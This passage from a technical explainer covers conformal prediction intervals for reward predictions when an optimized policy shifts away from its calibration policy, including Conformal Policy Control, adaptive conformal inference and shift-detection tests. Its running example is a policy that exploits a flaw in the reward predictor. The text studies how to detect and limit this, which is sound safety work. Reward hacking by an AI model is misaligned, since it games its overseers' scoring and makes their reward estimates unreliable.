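Fannjiang and colleagues used data on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Other researchers had measured the brightness of all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations in both red and blue light, so every design had a label. In each of 2,000 trials per setting, they drew 96, 192 or 384 proteins uniformly at random, fitted a ridge regression and sampled one design with probability proportional to

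e^(λ × predicted brightness).

This is the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength 1/λ, with uniform sampling as the starting policy. λ ranged from 0 (no optimization) to 6.

Coverage stayed close to the 90 percent target and was highest, at 92.4 percent, with 96 labels and λ = 6. The intervals widened as λ increased and narrowed with more labels. At λ = 6 with 96 or 192 labels, and at λ = 4 with 96 labels, many intervals contained the whole range of brightness in the data. The optimization did work, since many designs at λ = 4 and above reached a blue brightness of about 1.5, while most randomly drawn proteins were below 0.5.

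Fannjiang and colleagues also tried ordinary weights, treating the new policy as fixed. This method has no coverage guarantee here, but its intervals were often wider than necessary. So using the labels twice does not always reduce coverage, and the direction of the error depends on how the labels influence the policy. The two methods agreed more closely with more labels, a smaller λ or stronger regularization, all of which make the policy less sensitive to any single label. In those cases, ordinary weights can approximate the other method with less computation.

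A second experiment, on the protein shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, had more than 8.5 million labeled sequences, enough to split between training and calibration. Fannjiang and colleagues held out a million sequences, trained a neural network on the rest, and used 10,000 of the held-out labels for calibration in each of 500 trials. They randomized the ends of the sets to make the average coverage exactly 90 percent.

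Measured coverage was very close to 90 percent at every λ from 1 to 7. Almost no sets were unbounded up to λ = 4, but the unbounded share began to rise at λ = 5 and exceeded 17 percent at λ = 7, even with 10,000 calibration labels. If the unbounded sets always contain the label, the bounded sets at λ = 7 cover only about 88 percent of their labels.

Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the intervals to choose λ. In red light, for example, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2, fewer designs had an interval that lay entirely above the brightness of one of the original proteins. This warning is useful, but if a developer picks λ after seeing the intervals, λ depends on the calibration labels, so the guarantee for each fixed λ doesn't apply to the chosen one. To restore the guarantee, the swap calculation would have to repeat the choice of λ for every swap.

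### Many rounds

Feedback covariate shift covers one round of labeling and one new policy, but a developer may label some of the new policy's episodes, retrain, and repeat. Samuel Stanton and colleagues worked on this problem in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2023). Bayesian optimization searches for the best input to an unknown function by repeatedly fitting a model and choosing where to measure next.

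*Conformal Policy Control* describes a method that restricted the search to regions where the conformal sets would not be too wide. This was circular because the sets depend on the likelihood ratios, the ratios depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the sets. The method also relied on estimated ratios, and the available theory did not guarantee coverage after the first round.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, closed the theoretical gap. They showed that the guessing argument works for any joint distribution of the episodes that has a probability density f. Given the unordered pile of labeled episodes, the probability that episode i came last, and so is the new one, is

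pᵢ = (sum of f over all orders in which episode i comes last) / (sum of f over all orders).

If we use these probabilities as weights and put the new episode's weight at infinity, coverage is at least 1 − α. Under exchangeability, every order is equally likely, so each pᵢ is 1/51. If the policy change is fixed, pᵢ is a normalized likelihood ratio. In this view, such assumptions only make the weights easier to calculate.

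Without them, the calculation is usually impossible. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁶ ways to order 51 episodes. If the first 50 episodes came from one policy, their order among themselves doesn't matter, which leaves far fewer arrangements to check when there are few later episodes. With two later labeled episodes and the new one, 53 × 52 × 51 ≈ 141,000 arrangements remain, but with nine later labeled episodes and the new one, about 3 × 10¹⁷ remain. For each arrangement, we would also need to know which policies the developer would have trained along the way.

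As a practical approximation, *Conformal Policy Control* treats all past episodes as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. The ratio is then the probability of an episode under the new policy divided by its average probability under the old ones. Suppose half the labeled episodes came from a policy that exploits a flaw in the predictor in 5 percent of episodes, and half from one that does so in 20 percent, so the mixture exploits it in 12.5 percent. If the new policy exploits it in half its episodes, those episodes have a ratio of 4, compared with 10 if all the labels came from the first policy. The approximation does not account for the second policy's dependence on the first policy's labels, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

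### Making the choice part of the calibration

All of these methods provide intervals for a policy the developer has already chosen. Using the intervals to choose a policy adds a further dependence on the calibration labels, as in the example with ten styles. A developer can avoid this problem by making the choice part of the calibrated procedure and proving a guarantee for the result.

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) does this for deciding whether to treat a person. A treatment harms someone if their outcome is worse than it would have been without treatment. For each new person, the method calculates a conformal p-value, which is small when the person's score ranks far from the scores of calibration cases that suggest harm. The policy treats the person only if the p-value is at most α. Nobody can observe a person's outcome both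 with and without treatment, so the calibration uses observable stand-ins for harm.

In randomized experiments, the probability that a new person receives the treatment and is harmed by it is then at most α. This probability averages over the labeled data that shaped the policy, so it needs no separate correction for selection. The guarantee limits harm as a share of all people, treated or not. If α is 10 percent and the policy treats 12 percent of people, five in six of those treated could be harmed without violating the guarantee. The guarantee covers only yes/no treatments and outcomes, and the new people must come from the same population as the labeled ones.

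### Choosing how far the policy may move

*Conformal Policy Control* (CPC) addresses choices among many possible responses. The developer has a safe policy, whose average loss is acceptable, and an optimized policy, whose loss is unknown. The loss can be any bounded quantity, such as 1 for an unusable response and 0 for a usable one. The developer sets a risk tolerance α, which is the highest average loss they will accept, and the method finds a policy between the safe and optimized ones.

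It builds on conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to losses other than missing the label. Ordinary conformal risk control adjusts a setting, such as the width of an interval, and assumes that moving it in the safe direction never increases the loss, just as widening intervals never makes them miss more labels. Many losses don't meet this assumption. Suppose a developer removes claims from a medical answer if the model's confidence in them is below a threshold. Raising the threshold may remove a true claim and keep a false one, which increases the share of false claims in the answer.

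The paper's generalized conformal risk control handles such losses by starting from the safest setting. It moves toward riskier settings and stops before the first one at which the average calibration loss, including a worst-case loss for the new example, exceeds α. The expected loss is then at most

α + Kε,

where K limits how fast the loss changes with the setting, and ε limits how far the chosen setting moves on average when one calibration example replaces another. The extra term is necessary. The paper constructs three possible loss functions, two for calibration and one for the new example, for which every assignment of roles leads to the largest possible loss, 1.5 times α.

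The paper tests this method on GPT-3.5 Turbo's medical answers, which another model had split into separate claims. Over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims stayed at or below the target. The method kept at least as many true claims as either of two alternatives, and often many more.

For policies, the setting is a limit β on the likelihood ratio. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) The constrained policy gives response a to prompt x a probability proportional to

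min{ π_opt(a | x), β × π_safe(a | x) },

where π_opt is the optimized policy. With a very small β, the second term is always the smaller one, and rescaling the probabilities gives back the safe policy. With a very large β, the result is the optimized policy. The procedure is as follows.

1. Start with a β small enough to give the safe policy.
2. Weight each calibration episode by its likelihood ratio under the constrained policy. Add a hypothetical new episode with the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss, B.
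3. Calculate the weighted average loss. If it is at most α, increase β and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and use the last β that passed.
4. Draw responses from the optimized policy. Accept each with probability min{1, β × π_safe/π_opt}, and draw again after a rejection.

Step 4 always accepts a response if the optimized policy isn't much more likely to produce it than the safe policy is. When β is small, it is more efficient to draw from the safe policy and accept a response with probability min{1, π_opt/(β × π_safe)}.

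### An example with reward intervals

A developer could use CPC to limit how often reward intervals miss. In the example with two kinds of episodes, the intervals miss 10 percent of labels under the calibration policy and 46 percent under the optimized policy, which exploits the predictor's flaw in half of its episodes.

Suppose the developer tolerates a miss rate of 20 percent and has 50 labeled episodes that weren't used to build the intervals or train the policy. The intervals miss on 3 of the 48 ordinary episodes and on both of the exploiting ones. For the safe policy, the weighted average loss is (5 + 1)/51 ≈ 12 percent, which is below the 20 percent limit. The search stops at β ≈ 1.45. Rejection sampling then accepts every ordinary response and about one in seven exploiting responses, so the constrained policy exploits the flaw in 12.6 percent of its responses. Its true miss rate is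 16 percent. With unlimited labels, the search would continue to β ≈ 2.12, where the miss rate is exactly 20 percent.

The tolerance must be somewhat higher than the safe policy's own loss. If the developer set it at a miss rate of 10 percent, the safe policy would fail the first check, because the check assumes the worst-case loss for the new episode, and the developer would have to keep using the safe policy.

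### The guarantee and its stability term

The theorem in *Conformal Policy Control* bounds the expected loss of the constrained policy by

α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here ε limits the average relative change in β when one calibration episode is replaced by another. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 24 percent.

This term accounts for choosing β with the calibration labels. If β hardly depends on any single label, the constrained policy is almost a fixed policy. In the example, replacing an ordinary episode that the interval covers with an exploiting one that it misses lowers β from 1.45 to 1.05, a relative change of 37 percent. Most replacements change β far less, and ε averages over all of them, but a few rare episodes can still make the choice of β unstable when labels are scarce.

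The theorem requires only that the policy's probabilities change smoothly with β, and clipping guarantees this. If β changes by a factor of 1.1, no response's probability changes by more than that factor. The loss doesn't have to change smoothly, which is useful because a developer couldn't check that in advance. For generalized conformal risk control, the paper also shows how to compensate for the extra term when K is known, by running the procedure at a stricter level. It states that a similar result holds for policies.

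CPC still requires the developer to split the labels. Its proof assumes that the calibration labels did not influence the training of the optimized policy and affect the new responses only through β. However, the developer doesn't need a further set of labels to choose how far to move.

The theorem also assumes exact weights, which over several rounds require summing over all orders of the episodes. In practice, CPC replaces this sum with the mixture of past policies, estimates the largest possible weight from a sample of responses, and estimates the rescaling constant by simulation. A rare response with a larger weight than any in the sample would make the check too lenient. The experiments therefore test an approximation that the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

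### Results with and without control

One set of experiments tested CPC on active learning, in which a model selects the data points whose labels should improve it most. The three datasets covered a robot arm, airfoil noise and health care use. A Gaussian process regression model favored points where its predictions were most uncertain. The experimenters treated the more unusual points as likely to be infeasible, so the model tended to select infeasible ones. CPC kept the rate of infeasible selections at the tolerated 20 percent while the model's test error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without CPC.

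A harder test used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols. The score came from synthetic functions that imitate biomolecular design, in which many sequences are infeasible. The safe policy learned from improvements found by a simple search method. In each later round, the model trained on comparisons between its own better and worse sequences.

Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80 percent. CPC kept it within the stated tolerance, and the sequences' scores still improved. Moderate control gave slightly better final results than none, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences. However, this advantage appeared at tolerances above 60 percent, a far higher failure rate than most developers would accept in a deployed system.

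The paper also compares CPC with a standard method for constrained Bayesian optimization on a two-dimensional problem. CPC kept violations well below the 40 percent limit at all three sampling temperatures. The standard method exceeded the limit each time, and lowering its temperature reduced violations only slightly in the early rounds. CPC's rewards were about as high or higher.

All of these policy experiments based the loss on whether a choice was feasible, which the experimenters could check exactly. None based it on whether an interval missed the reward label. Applying CPC to reward intervals would require an expert to score every calibration episode, and a change in the expert's standards would invalidate the weights.

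Having a safe policy is the hardest requirement to meet in some settings and easy to meet in others. For reward intervals, the calibration policy qualifies as safe if the intervals were valid for it and the tolerance is slightly larger than their miss rate. For harmful responses, the developer needs to know that an existing policy's risk is acceptable, and CPC can't establish that from a handful of labels.

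Like marginal coverage, the guarantee holds on average over prompts and calibration sets, so the constrained policy could exceed the tolerance on medical questions and stay far below it elsewhere. The prompt distribution must also stay the same, because CPC corrects only for the change in the policy.

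## Can fresh labels keep the intervals calibrated during training?

The methods so far rely on labels collected before the new policy existed. If an expert keeps scoring some episodes while the policy trains, the developer can also correct the intervals as they go wrong. This correction needs no likelihood ratios, and it works even if the prompts or the expert's standards change.

### Adaptive conformal inference

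Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the basic rule. It is ordinary conformal prediction with a tolerated miss rate that changes over time. The target α stays fixed, but a working level αₜ determines which calibration error sets the width of the interval for episode t. After the expert labels the episode, the level moves:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

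where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Suppose the level starts at 0.1 and there are 50 calibration errors, so the interval uses the 46th smallest error. After one miss, the level is 0.055 and the interval uses the 49th smallest. A second miss lowers the level to 0.01, which is too strict for 50 errors, so the interval spans the whole reward scale. Two hits raise the level to 0.02, and the interval is finite again.

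Adding up the updates over T labeled episodes gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses), with t = T.

The left side can't grow without limit. At a level below 0, the interval contains every label, so the next move is upward. At a level above 1, the interval is empty and the next move is downward. Each move is smaller than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Dividing by γT gives the bound that Gibbs and Candès prove:

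|miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

For α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the right side is 0.95/(0.05T) = 19/T. Bringing it down to 0.02 takes 950 labels.

Most of those labels are needed only to rule out intervals that are too wide. Misses can exceed the target only if the level has fallen, and it can fall by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. There are therefore never more than 0.15/0.05 = 3 excess misses, so the miss rate is at most 12 percent after 150 labels. The level can rise much further than it can fall, so ruling out a miss rate below 8 percent takes all 950 labels.

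The table shows how the step size changes these numbers, again with 50 calibration errors and a starting level of 0.1.

| Step size γ | Labels for a miss rate of 8–12% | Labels for a miss rate of at most 12% | Interval after one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9,050 | 1,050 | uses the 47th smallest error |
| 0.05 | 950 | 150 | uses the 49th smallest error |
| 0.2 | 275 | 75 | whole scale for five episodes |

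The bound holds for every sequence of episodes because its derivation doesn't use probability. It therefore holds even if the policy reacts to the intervals, trains on their lower ends, or drifts toward episodes where the predictor is inaccurate. Such feedback invalidates the guarantee of weighted conformal prediction.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule with γ = 0.005 on two kinds of data. In the first test, a standard financial model predicted the daily volatility of stock prices. They show results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because intervals with a fixed level clearly failed on them. The fixed intervals for Fannie Mae, for example, stopped covering the volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. Over windows of 500 trading days, the adaptive intervals' coverage stayed as close to 90 percent as it would have if each interval had independently had a 10 percent chance of missing.

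The second test predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with about 3,000 counties ordered from east to west. Adaptive intervals maintained coverage, while fixed intervals lost it at each change of time zone. After 3,000 labels, the bound allows coverage to deviate by 6 percentage points, so the adaptive rule did better than its worst case.

Coverage also depended on the nonconformity score. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing the error by the predicted volatility, coverage fluctuated much more, even with adaptation. For rewards, dividing the error by the disagreement within an ensemble could help similarly, if disagreement rises when the policy reaches unfamiliar episodes.

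### What the long-run average leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it concerns average coverage over the whole stream. During training, the stream mixes episodes from many policies, but the developer mostly cares about the current policy.

Suppose the policy produces easy episodes, and 60 hits in a row raise the level from 0.1 to 0.4. The policy then begins to exploit a flaw in the predictor. Summing the updates over the next 95 labels gives a limit of 9.5 + (0.4 + 0.05)/0.05 = 18.5 misses. The latest policy can therefore have a 19 percent miss rate without violating the bound, because the earlier hits offset the misses.

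Gibbs and Candès also bound the error at a single time step, under stronger assumptions. The environment must switch between states without reacting to the intervals, and the rule must have run long enough to settle. Even with ideal quantiles and no shift, the bound on the typical (root-mean-square) deviation from the 10 percent target is 16 percentage points at γ = 0.05. The bound falls to 5 points at γ = 0.005, but the rule then adapts more slowly.

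Correct average coverage can also come from useless intervals. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2024) points out that a method can reach 90 percent coverage by returning every possible label 90 percent of the time and an empty set otherwise. Adaptive conformal inference can behave similarly. Suppose all 50 calibration errors are below 2 points, but the new policy exploits a flaw that makes every error 5 points. Any finite interval then misses. After each miss, the level is too low for a finite interval until nine hits have raised it again. The developer repeatedly gets nine intervals that span the whole scale and then a narrow one that misses, which makes coverage exactly 90 percent.

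Replacing old calibration errors with recent ones solves this particular problem, because the calibration set then includes the 5-point errors. Gibbs and Candès do this in the stock experiment, where both the model and the calibration errors are based on the last 1,250 trading days.

### Labeling a random sample

The bound covers only labeled episodes, and the developer already knows the expert's score for those. The intervals are needed for all the others. Random labeling extends the guarantee to them, as Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, show. If each episode has a probability p of getting a label, the developer divides the step by p:

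αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + (γ/p)(α − missₜ) if the expert labels episode t, and αₜ₊₁ = αₜ otherwise.

With p = 0.05, the expert labels one episode in 20, and each label is weighted by 20. Averaged over the random choice of which episodes to label, the level moves as much as it would if the expert labeled every episode. The earlier derivation then bounds the expected miss rate over all episodes. This holds even if the policy changes in response to past intervals, provided those changes don't depend on which future episodes the expert will label.

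The number of labels needed depends on how far each label moves the level. If γ/p = 0.05, the bound is 19/(pT), so getting it down to 0.02 again takes about 950 labels. These can come from 950 episodes or be spread over 19,000.

A larger step reaches the same bound with fewer labels, but each miss widens the intervals more. With γ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, the bound reaches 0.02 after 1,900 episodes, which takes 95 labels on average. Each miss lowers the level by 0.9. After a miss at a level of 0.1, the intervals span the whole scale until nine more labels arrive, which takes about 180 episodes.

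The bound from Zhao and colleagues can hold only on average, though they state it as if it held on every run. In an unlucky run, the expert might label only episodes that the intervals cover, and the rule would never adjust for the misses. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, correctly state the guarantee for expected coverage, as does *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025). With 950 labels and a miss rate near 10 percent, random variation in which episodes are labeled typically adds an error of about one percentage point.

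### Labeling suspicious episodes

Suppose a tenth of all episodes look suspicious and the expert labels only those. The rule then targets a 10 percent miss rate among suspicious episodes, which makes the intervals too wide for the rest. If the expert labels only episodes that look normal, the rule never adjusts for misses on suspicious ones, and the intervals are too narrow.

The correction divides each step by that episode's labeling probability. If the expert labels half of the suspicious episodes and 5 percent of the others, a label on a normal-looking episode moves the level ten times as far as a label on a suspicious one. Every episode needs some chance of being labeled, because no correction can make up for a group that the expert never labels.

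Zhao and colleagues used this idea to decide when a robot should ask for help. The labels were an expert's actions instead of rewards, and the robot was more likely to ask when its interval was wide. The expert also stepped in at random 20 percent of the time. In a simulation, the robot learned to carry a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to a different goal partway through. The expert's share of the actions immediately rose from about 20 to 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent for a method based on ensemble disagreement.

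The conformal intervals missed at most 40 percent of the expert's actions after the switch, and later about 20 percent. The ensemble's intervals missed all of them at first and about 40 percent later. A run lasted at most 100 steps, and the intervals started over in each training session, so the long-run bound barely constrains these results. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot tasks are too short for an asymptotic guarantee.

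They also tested sparse labels on Amazon's stock price, with 10 percent of days labeled. Dividing by p improved coverage at the smallest step size, but at the largest it made the intervals much wider without improving coverage.

Wang and colleagues add prior knowledge about the likely size of the errors. Their rule adjusts the interval's width directly, and a step of a given size changes the width more where the prior predicts few errors. They tested the rule on the task of locating devices in three buildings from wireless signals, with labels for 50, 30 and 10 percent of the cases. Over 2,400 cases, the miss rate converged to the 10 percent target. A Bayesian method with the same prior but no coverage guarantee ended with a miss rate above the target.

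### When the interval decides which labels arrive

The interval can determine what the developer learns. For example, an expert might see a short list of plausible scores and either pick one or answer "none of these". If the expert answers "none of these", the developer learns that the interval missed but not how large the error was. Adding only the known errors to the calibration pool would fill it with small errors and make later intervals too narrow. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* shows that this bias can make adaptive conformal inference lose coverage. Its own method corrects the bias for independent draws from one distribution, an assumption that a changing policy violates. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends the approach to arbitrary data streams.

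*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies an even more restrictive case, in which each input gets either a prediction set or a label, but never both. Its method requests labels at random. For each label, it calculates how well every threshold in a fixed list would have done, giving credit for covering the label and more credit for a tighter threshold. It then uses thresholds with better records more often.

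For a stream of T inputs and a list of M thresholds, expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where β is a setting that plays the role of the target. The method requests about T^(2/3) labels. With six thresholds and 10,000 inputs, it uses about 460 labels and guarantees coverage within 17 percentage points of β. Guaranteeing coverage within 2 points would take about 34,000 labels from a stream of 6.2 million. Choosing inputs to label more cleverly can't improve the worst case, as Skalse and colleagues prove.

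In practice the method did much better than this bound. Skalse and colleagues applied it to a small language model that sorted prompts into 14 categories, one safe and 13 harmful. The model's accuracy was 79 percent on ordinary prompts and 59 percent on prompts rewritten to evade detection. With labels for about 5 percent of prompts, the method achieved similar coverage to adaptive conformal inference, which saw every label, but needed somewhat larger sets.

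The guarantee assumes that the stream is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a policy that trains on the method's output. A developer with an expert on hand is also less constrained than this setting assumes, because the developer can still calculate the interval after the expert labels an episode and check whether it would have contained the label.

### Refinements of the basic rule

Choosing the step size γ requires guessing how fast the policy will change. In a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès tune γ automatically as labels arrive. The new procedure is also designed to perform well over every stretch of a given length, which addresses the problem of early hits offsetting later misses.

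Quantile tracking, the rule that Zhao and colleagues build on, avoids sudden jumps to the whole reward scale by adjusting the half-width q directly. With a step size of 0.5 points, a miss adds 0.45 to q and a hit subtracts 0.05. It responds more slowly to large errors, since raising q from 1.5 to 6 takes ten misses in a row. Conformal PID control, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani proposed in 2023, addresses this with ideas from control engineering. It adds a correction that grows as misses accumulate and a forecast of the next error.

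Recency weights provide a guarantee for the next episode instead of an average over the past. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* analyzes weights that the developer fixes in advance, such as 0.95 for the latest label and 0.95² for the one before. With a long history, these weights add up to about 19. The new episode has a weight of 1, which is placed at infinity. This is about 5 percent of the total weight, so 90 percent intervals are finite because they can leave out up to 10 percent.

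If the episodes are independent, the loss of coverage is at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distances between the old episodes' distributions and the new episode's distribution. If the share of exploiting episodes rises by one percentage point every ten labels, the distance grows by 0.001 per label and the loss is at most 3.8 percentage points. If the share instead jumps from 5 to 50 percent, the bound on the loss falls below 9 points after about 45 new labels. If the developer also trains the policy on these labels, the episodes are no longer independent and this simple form of the bound no longer applies.

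### Testing for a shift

Some developers may prefer to label only a few episodes and label more when something has changed. A conformal martingale test can signal when more labels are needed. It ranks each new error among all earlier ones. If the episodes are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, whatever the earlier ranks were. The test tracks the winnings from bets against this pattern.

Suppose the test starts with 1 unit of money and bets all of it on each label. If the new error ranks among the largest tenth, the money is multiplied by 4, and otherwise by 2/3. Under exchangeability this is a fair bet, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. The developer can check the total after every label and raise an alarm if it reaches 20 units. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/20, or 5 percent, however long the test runs.

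When the new policy exploits the flaw in half of its episodes, about 46 percent of its errors rank among the largest tenth. With many earlier labels for comparison, the money reaches 20 units after roughly 8 labels. If a smaller shift puts only 20 percent of errors in that tenth, this bet usually loses money over many labels, because its frequent losses outweigh its occasional large gains. A more cautious bet, with factors of 2 and 8/9, reaches 20 units after about 70 labels. The labeled episodes have to be a random sample, because choosing episodes that look suspicious would set off the alarm even without a shift.

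Drew Prinster and colleagues extended these tests to weighted conformal prediction in 2025, so a shift that the weights already correct for doesn't trigger an alarm, but an unexpected shift still can.

When an alarm shows that the errors have changed, the developer can pause training, have the expert label 50 random episodes from the current policy, and recalibrate the intervals. This restores the ordinary guarantee of 46/51 for that policy. Ten such pauses use 500 labels, about half of the 950 in the bound for adaptive conformal inference. However, each guarantee stops applying when training resumes, whereas the adaptive rule keeps correcting the intervals as the policy changes. *Conformal Policy Control* instead limits how far the policy can move.

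## How wide do the intervals become, and how many labels do they need?

Reweighting can restore 90 percent coverage after a policy change, but for some episodes the resulting interval spans the whole reward scale. Whether this happens depends only on the likelihood ratios and the number of labels, so it can happen even with a perfect predictor.

### When an interval spans the whole scale

Let W be the sum of the calibration episodes' likelihood ratios and w the ratio of the new episode. Weighted conformal prediction places a share w/(W + w) of the probability at infinity. If that share exceeds α, the finite errors together hold less than 1 − α, so the weighted quantile is infinite. Rearranging w/(W + w) > α gives the condition for an unbounded interval:

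w > W × α/(1 − α).

The ratios average 1 under the calibration policy, so W is usually close to the number of labels. With 50 labels and a 90 percent level, the limit is 50/9 ≈ 5.6. An episode that the new policy produces six times as often as the calibration policy did exceeds this limit, so on a scale from 0 to 10 its interval covers the whole range. The limit falls to 2.6 at the 95 percent level and rises to 12.5 at the 80 percent level.

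In the two-kinds example, exploiting episodes have a ratio of 10, so W must be at least 90 for their intervals to be finite. A set of 50 labels reaches that only if it contains seven or more exploiting episodes, which happens about 1 percent of the time. Half of the new policy's episodes exploit the flaw, so about half of its intervals span the whole scale. At the 80 percent level, two exploiting episodes in the calibration set are enough for a finite interval, and about 72 percent of sets contain at least two.

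Calibrating the two ends of the interval separately, as Foffano and colleagues do, lowers the ratio at which the interval becomes infinite, because each end gets only half the allowed miss rate. With 50 labels, that ratio falls from 5.6 to 2.6. A developer with few labels could lose more from this reduction than they gain from the better centering.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights also make finite intervals less reliable, because a few heavy episodes determine the quantile. Tibshirani and colleagues describe this with a common heuristic, the effective sample size:

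(w₁ + … + w_m)² / (w₁² + … + w_m²).

The effective sample size of m weighted labels is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². If m independent quantities have the same variance, their weighted average varies as much as a plain average of this many of them. With equal weights, the formula gives m. In the two-kinds example, with 47 ordinary episodes and 3 exploiting ones, it gives 54.7²/313 ≈ 9.6, so the 50 labels are equivalent to about ten equally weighted ones.

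For large m, the effective sample size is close to m divided by the average ratio among the new policy's episodes. An episode with that average ratio therefore gets a finite 90 percent interval when the effective sample size is at least nine, the same as the minimum number of labels without a shift. In the two-kinds example, the effective sample size is above nine, but exploiting episodes still usually get unbounded intervals because their ratio is well above the average of 5.3.

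The KL divergence also limits the effective sample size. The average of a positive quantity is at least e raised to the average of its logarithm. For the likelihood ratio, the average logarithm is the KL divergence, so the average ratio is at least e^KL. In large samples, m labels therefore give an effective sample size of at most m/e^KL. At a divergence of 2, 50 labels give an effective sample size of at most seven. Reaching an effective sample size of nine takes at least 67 labels at a divergence of 2 and 1,336 at a divergence of 5.

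For best-of-n, we can calculate these quantities exactly from the ratio n × uⁿ⁻¹, which averages n²/(2n − 1). The table assumes 50 labels whose weights add up to 50.

| n | KL divergence | Largest ratio | Effective sample size | Intervals that span the whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 | 22 | 0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 | 6 | 68% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 64 | 1.6 | 92% |

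With 150 labels, best-of-16 no longer produces intervals that span the whole scale, but about 75 percent of the intervals for best-of-64 still do.

The effective sample size can be misleading if it's computed from the calibration weights alone. In the two-kinds example, about one calibration set in 13 contains no exploiting episodes. All the weights are then equal, and the formula gives 50, as if the policy hadn't changed. It's safer to calculate the ratios for the new policy's own episodes, which needs no labels, and count how many exceed W/9.

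### What a limit on the drift is worth

A developer may know a limit on the drift without being able to calculate every ratio. Some limits are far more useful than others.

Suppose no episode is more than B times as probable under the new policy as under the calibration policy. Then, for any fixed calibration set, a miss is also at most B times as probable under the new policy. If the intervals miss at most α/B of the labels under the calibration policy, they miss at most α of them under the new one. The developer can therefore run ordinary, unweighted conformal prediction at the stricter level α/B. A finite interval then requires at least B/α − 1 labels, which is 39 for best-of-4 and 159 for best-of-16 for 90 percent coverage.

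The argument works even if the new policy depends on the calibration labels, as long as the limit B holds for whatever policy results. In the example with ten styles, where the developer chose the style with the narrowest interval, B is 10. With 99 calibration labels, an interval of plus or minus the largest error among all of them has at least 90 percent coverage, despite the selection. The predictor still needs its own training labels.

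The stricter level widens the interval because it allows for the worst case, in which every miss becomes B times as common. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and labels are plentiful, the half-width rises from 1.64 without a shift to 2.24 for best-of-4 and 2.73 for best-of-16. Exact weights would keep it at 1.64 if high-scoring responses are no harder to judge than others. The half-width can also jump when a few errors are much larger than the rest, because the quantile at the stricter level is more likely to be one of them.

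A limit on the KL divergence is much weaker. Let b be the miss rate under the calibration policy and a the miss rate under the new one. Sorting episodes into hits and misses discards information, which can't increase the divergence, so

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ KL.

To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10 percent, we set a = 0.1 and solve for b. The divergence for best-of-4 is 0.636, which gives b ≈ 0.000067. The developer would have to calibrate at the 99.993 percent level and would need about 15,000 labels for a finite interval, instead of 39.

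The KL divergence can hide a very large ratio between an episode's probability under the new policy and under the calibration policy, because it averages the logarithms of these ratios. If a new policy spends 10 percent of its episodes on an exploit that the calibration policy used about once in 15,000 episodes, those episodes have a ratio of about 1,500. The logarithm of 1,500 is only 7.3, so they add 0.73 to the divergence. The other episodes become slightly rarer and subtract 0.09. The total, 0.64, is the same as for best-of-4, whose largest ratio is 4. A developer who knows only the KL divergence can't tell these two policies apart, and a calibration set of 50 or even 1,000 labels would probably contain no example of the exploit.

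A limit on the average ratio among the new policy's episodes lies between the two. If R is that average, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

(a − b)² / (b(1 − b)) ≤ R − 1.

The table shows how many labels a finite 90 percent interval needs for best-of-n under each kind of knowledge.

| n | Limit on the largest ratio | Limit on the average ratio | Limit on the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 50 | 168 |
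| 4 | 39 | 147 | about 15,000 |
| 16 | 159 | 744 | about 2.4 billion |

Training with a KL penalty alone does little to protect coverage. With 50 labels, the bound permits a finite 90 percent interval only if the divergence is at most 0.086. With 1,000 labels, the limit is 0.37. A developer who has both models already has the log probabilities used to compute the divergence, and could use the individual probability ratios instead of their average logarithm.

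### Robust conformal prediction

These calculations follow a general method from *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020). The paper constructs prediction sets that keep nearly the right coverage for every new distribution within a chosen f-divergence of the old one. An f-divergence is the average, under the old distribution, of a convex function f of the likelihood ratio. Examples are KL divergence, with f(z) = z ln z, and total variation distance, with f(z) = ½|z − 1|.

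The recipe has three steps.

1. Choose a divergence and a limit on the shift.
2. For each coverage β under the old distribution, find g(β), the lowest coverage that any distribution within the limit could have.
3. Calibrate at a level β for which g(β) is at least 1 − α.

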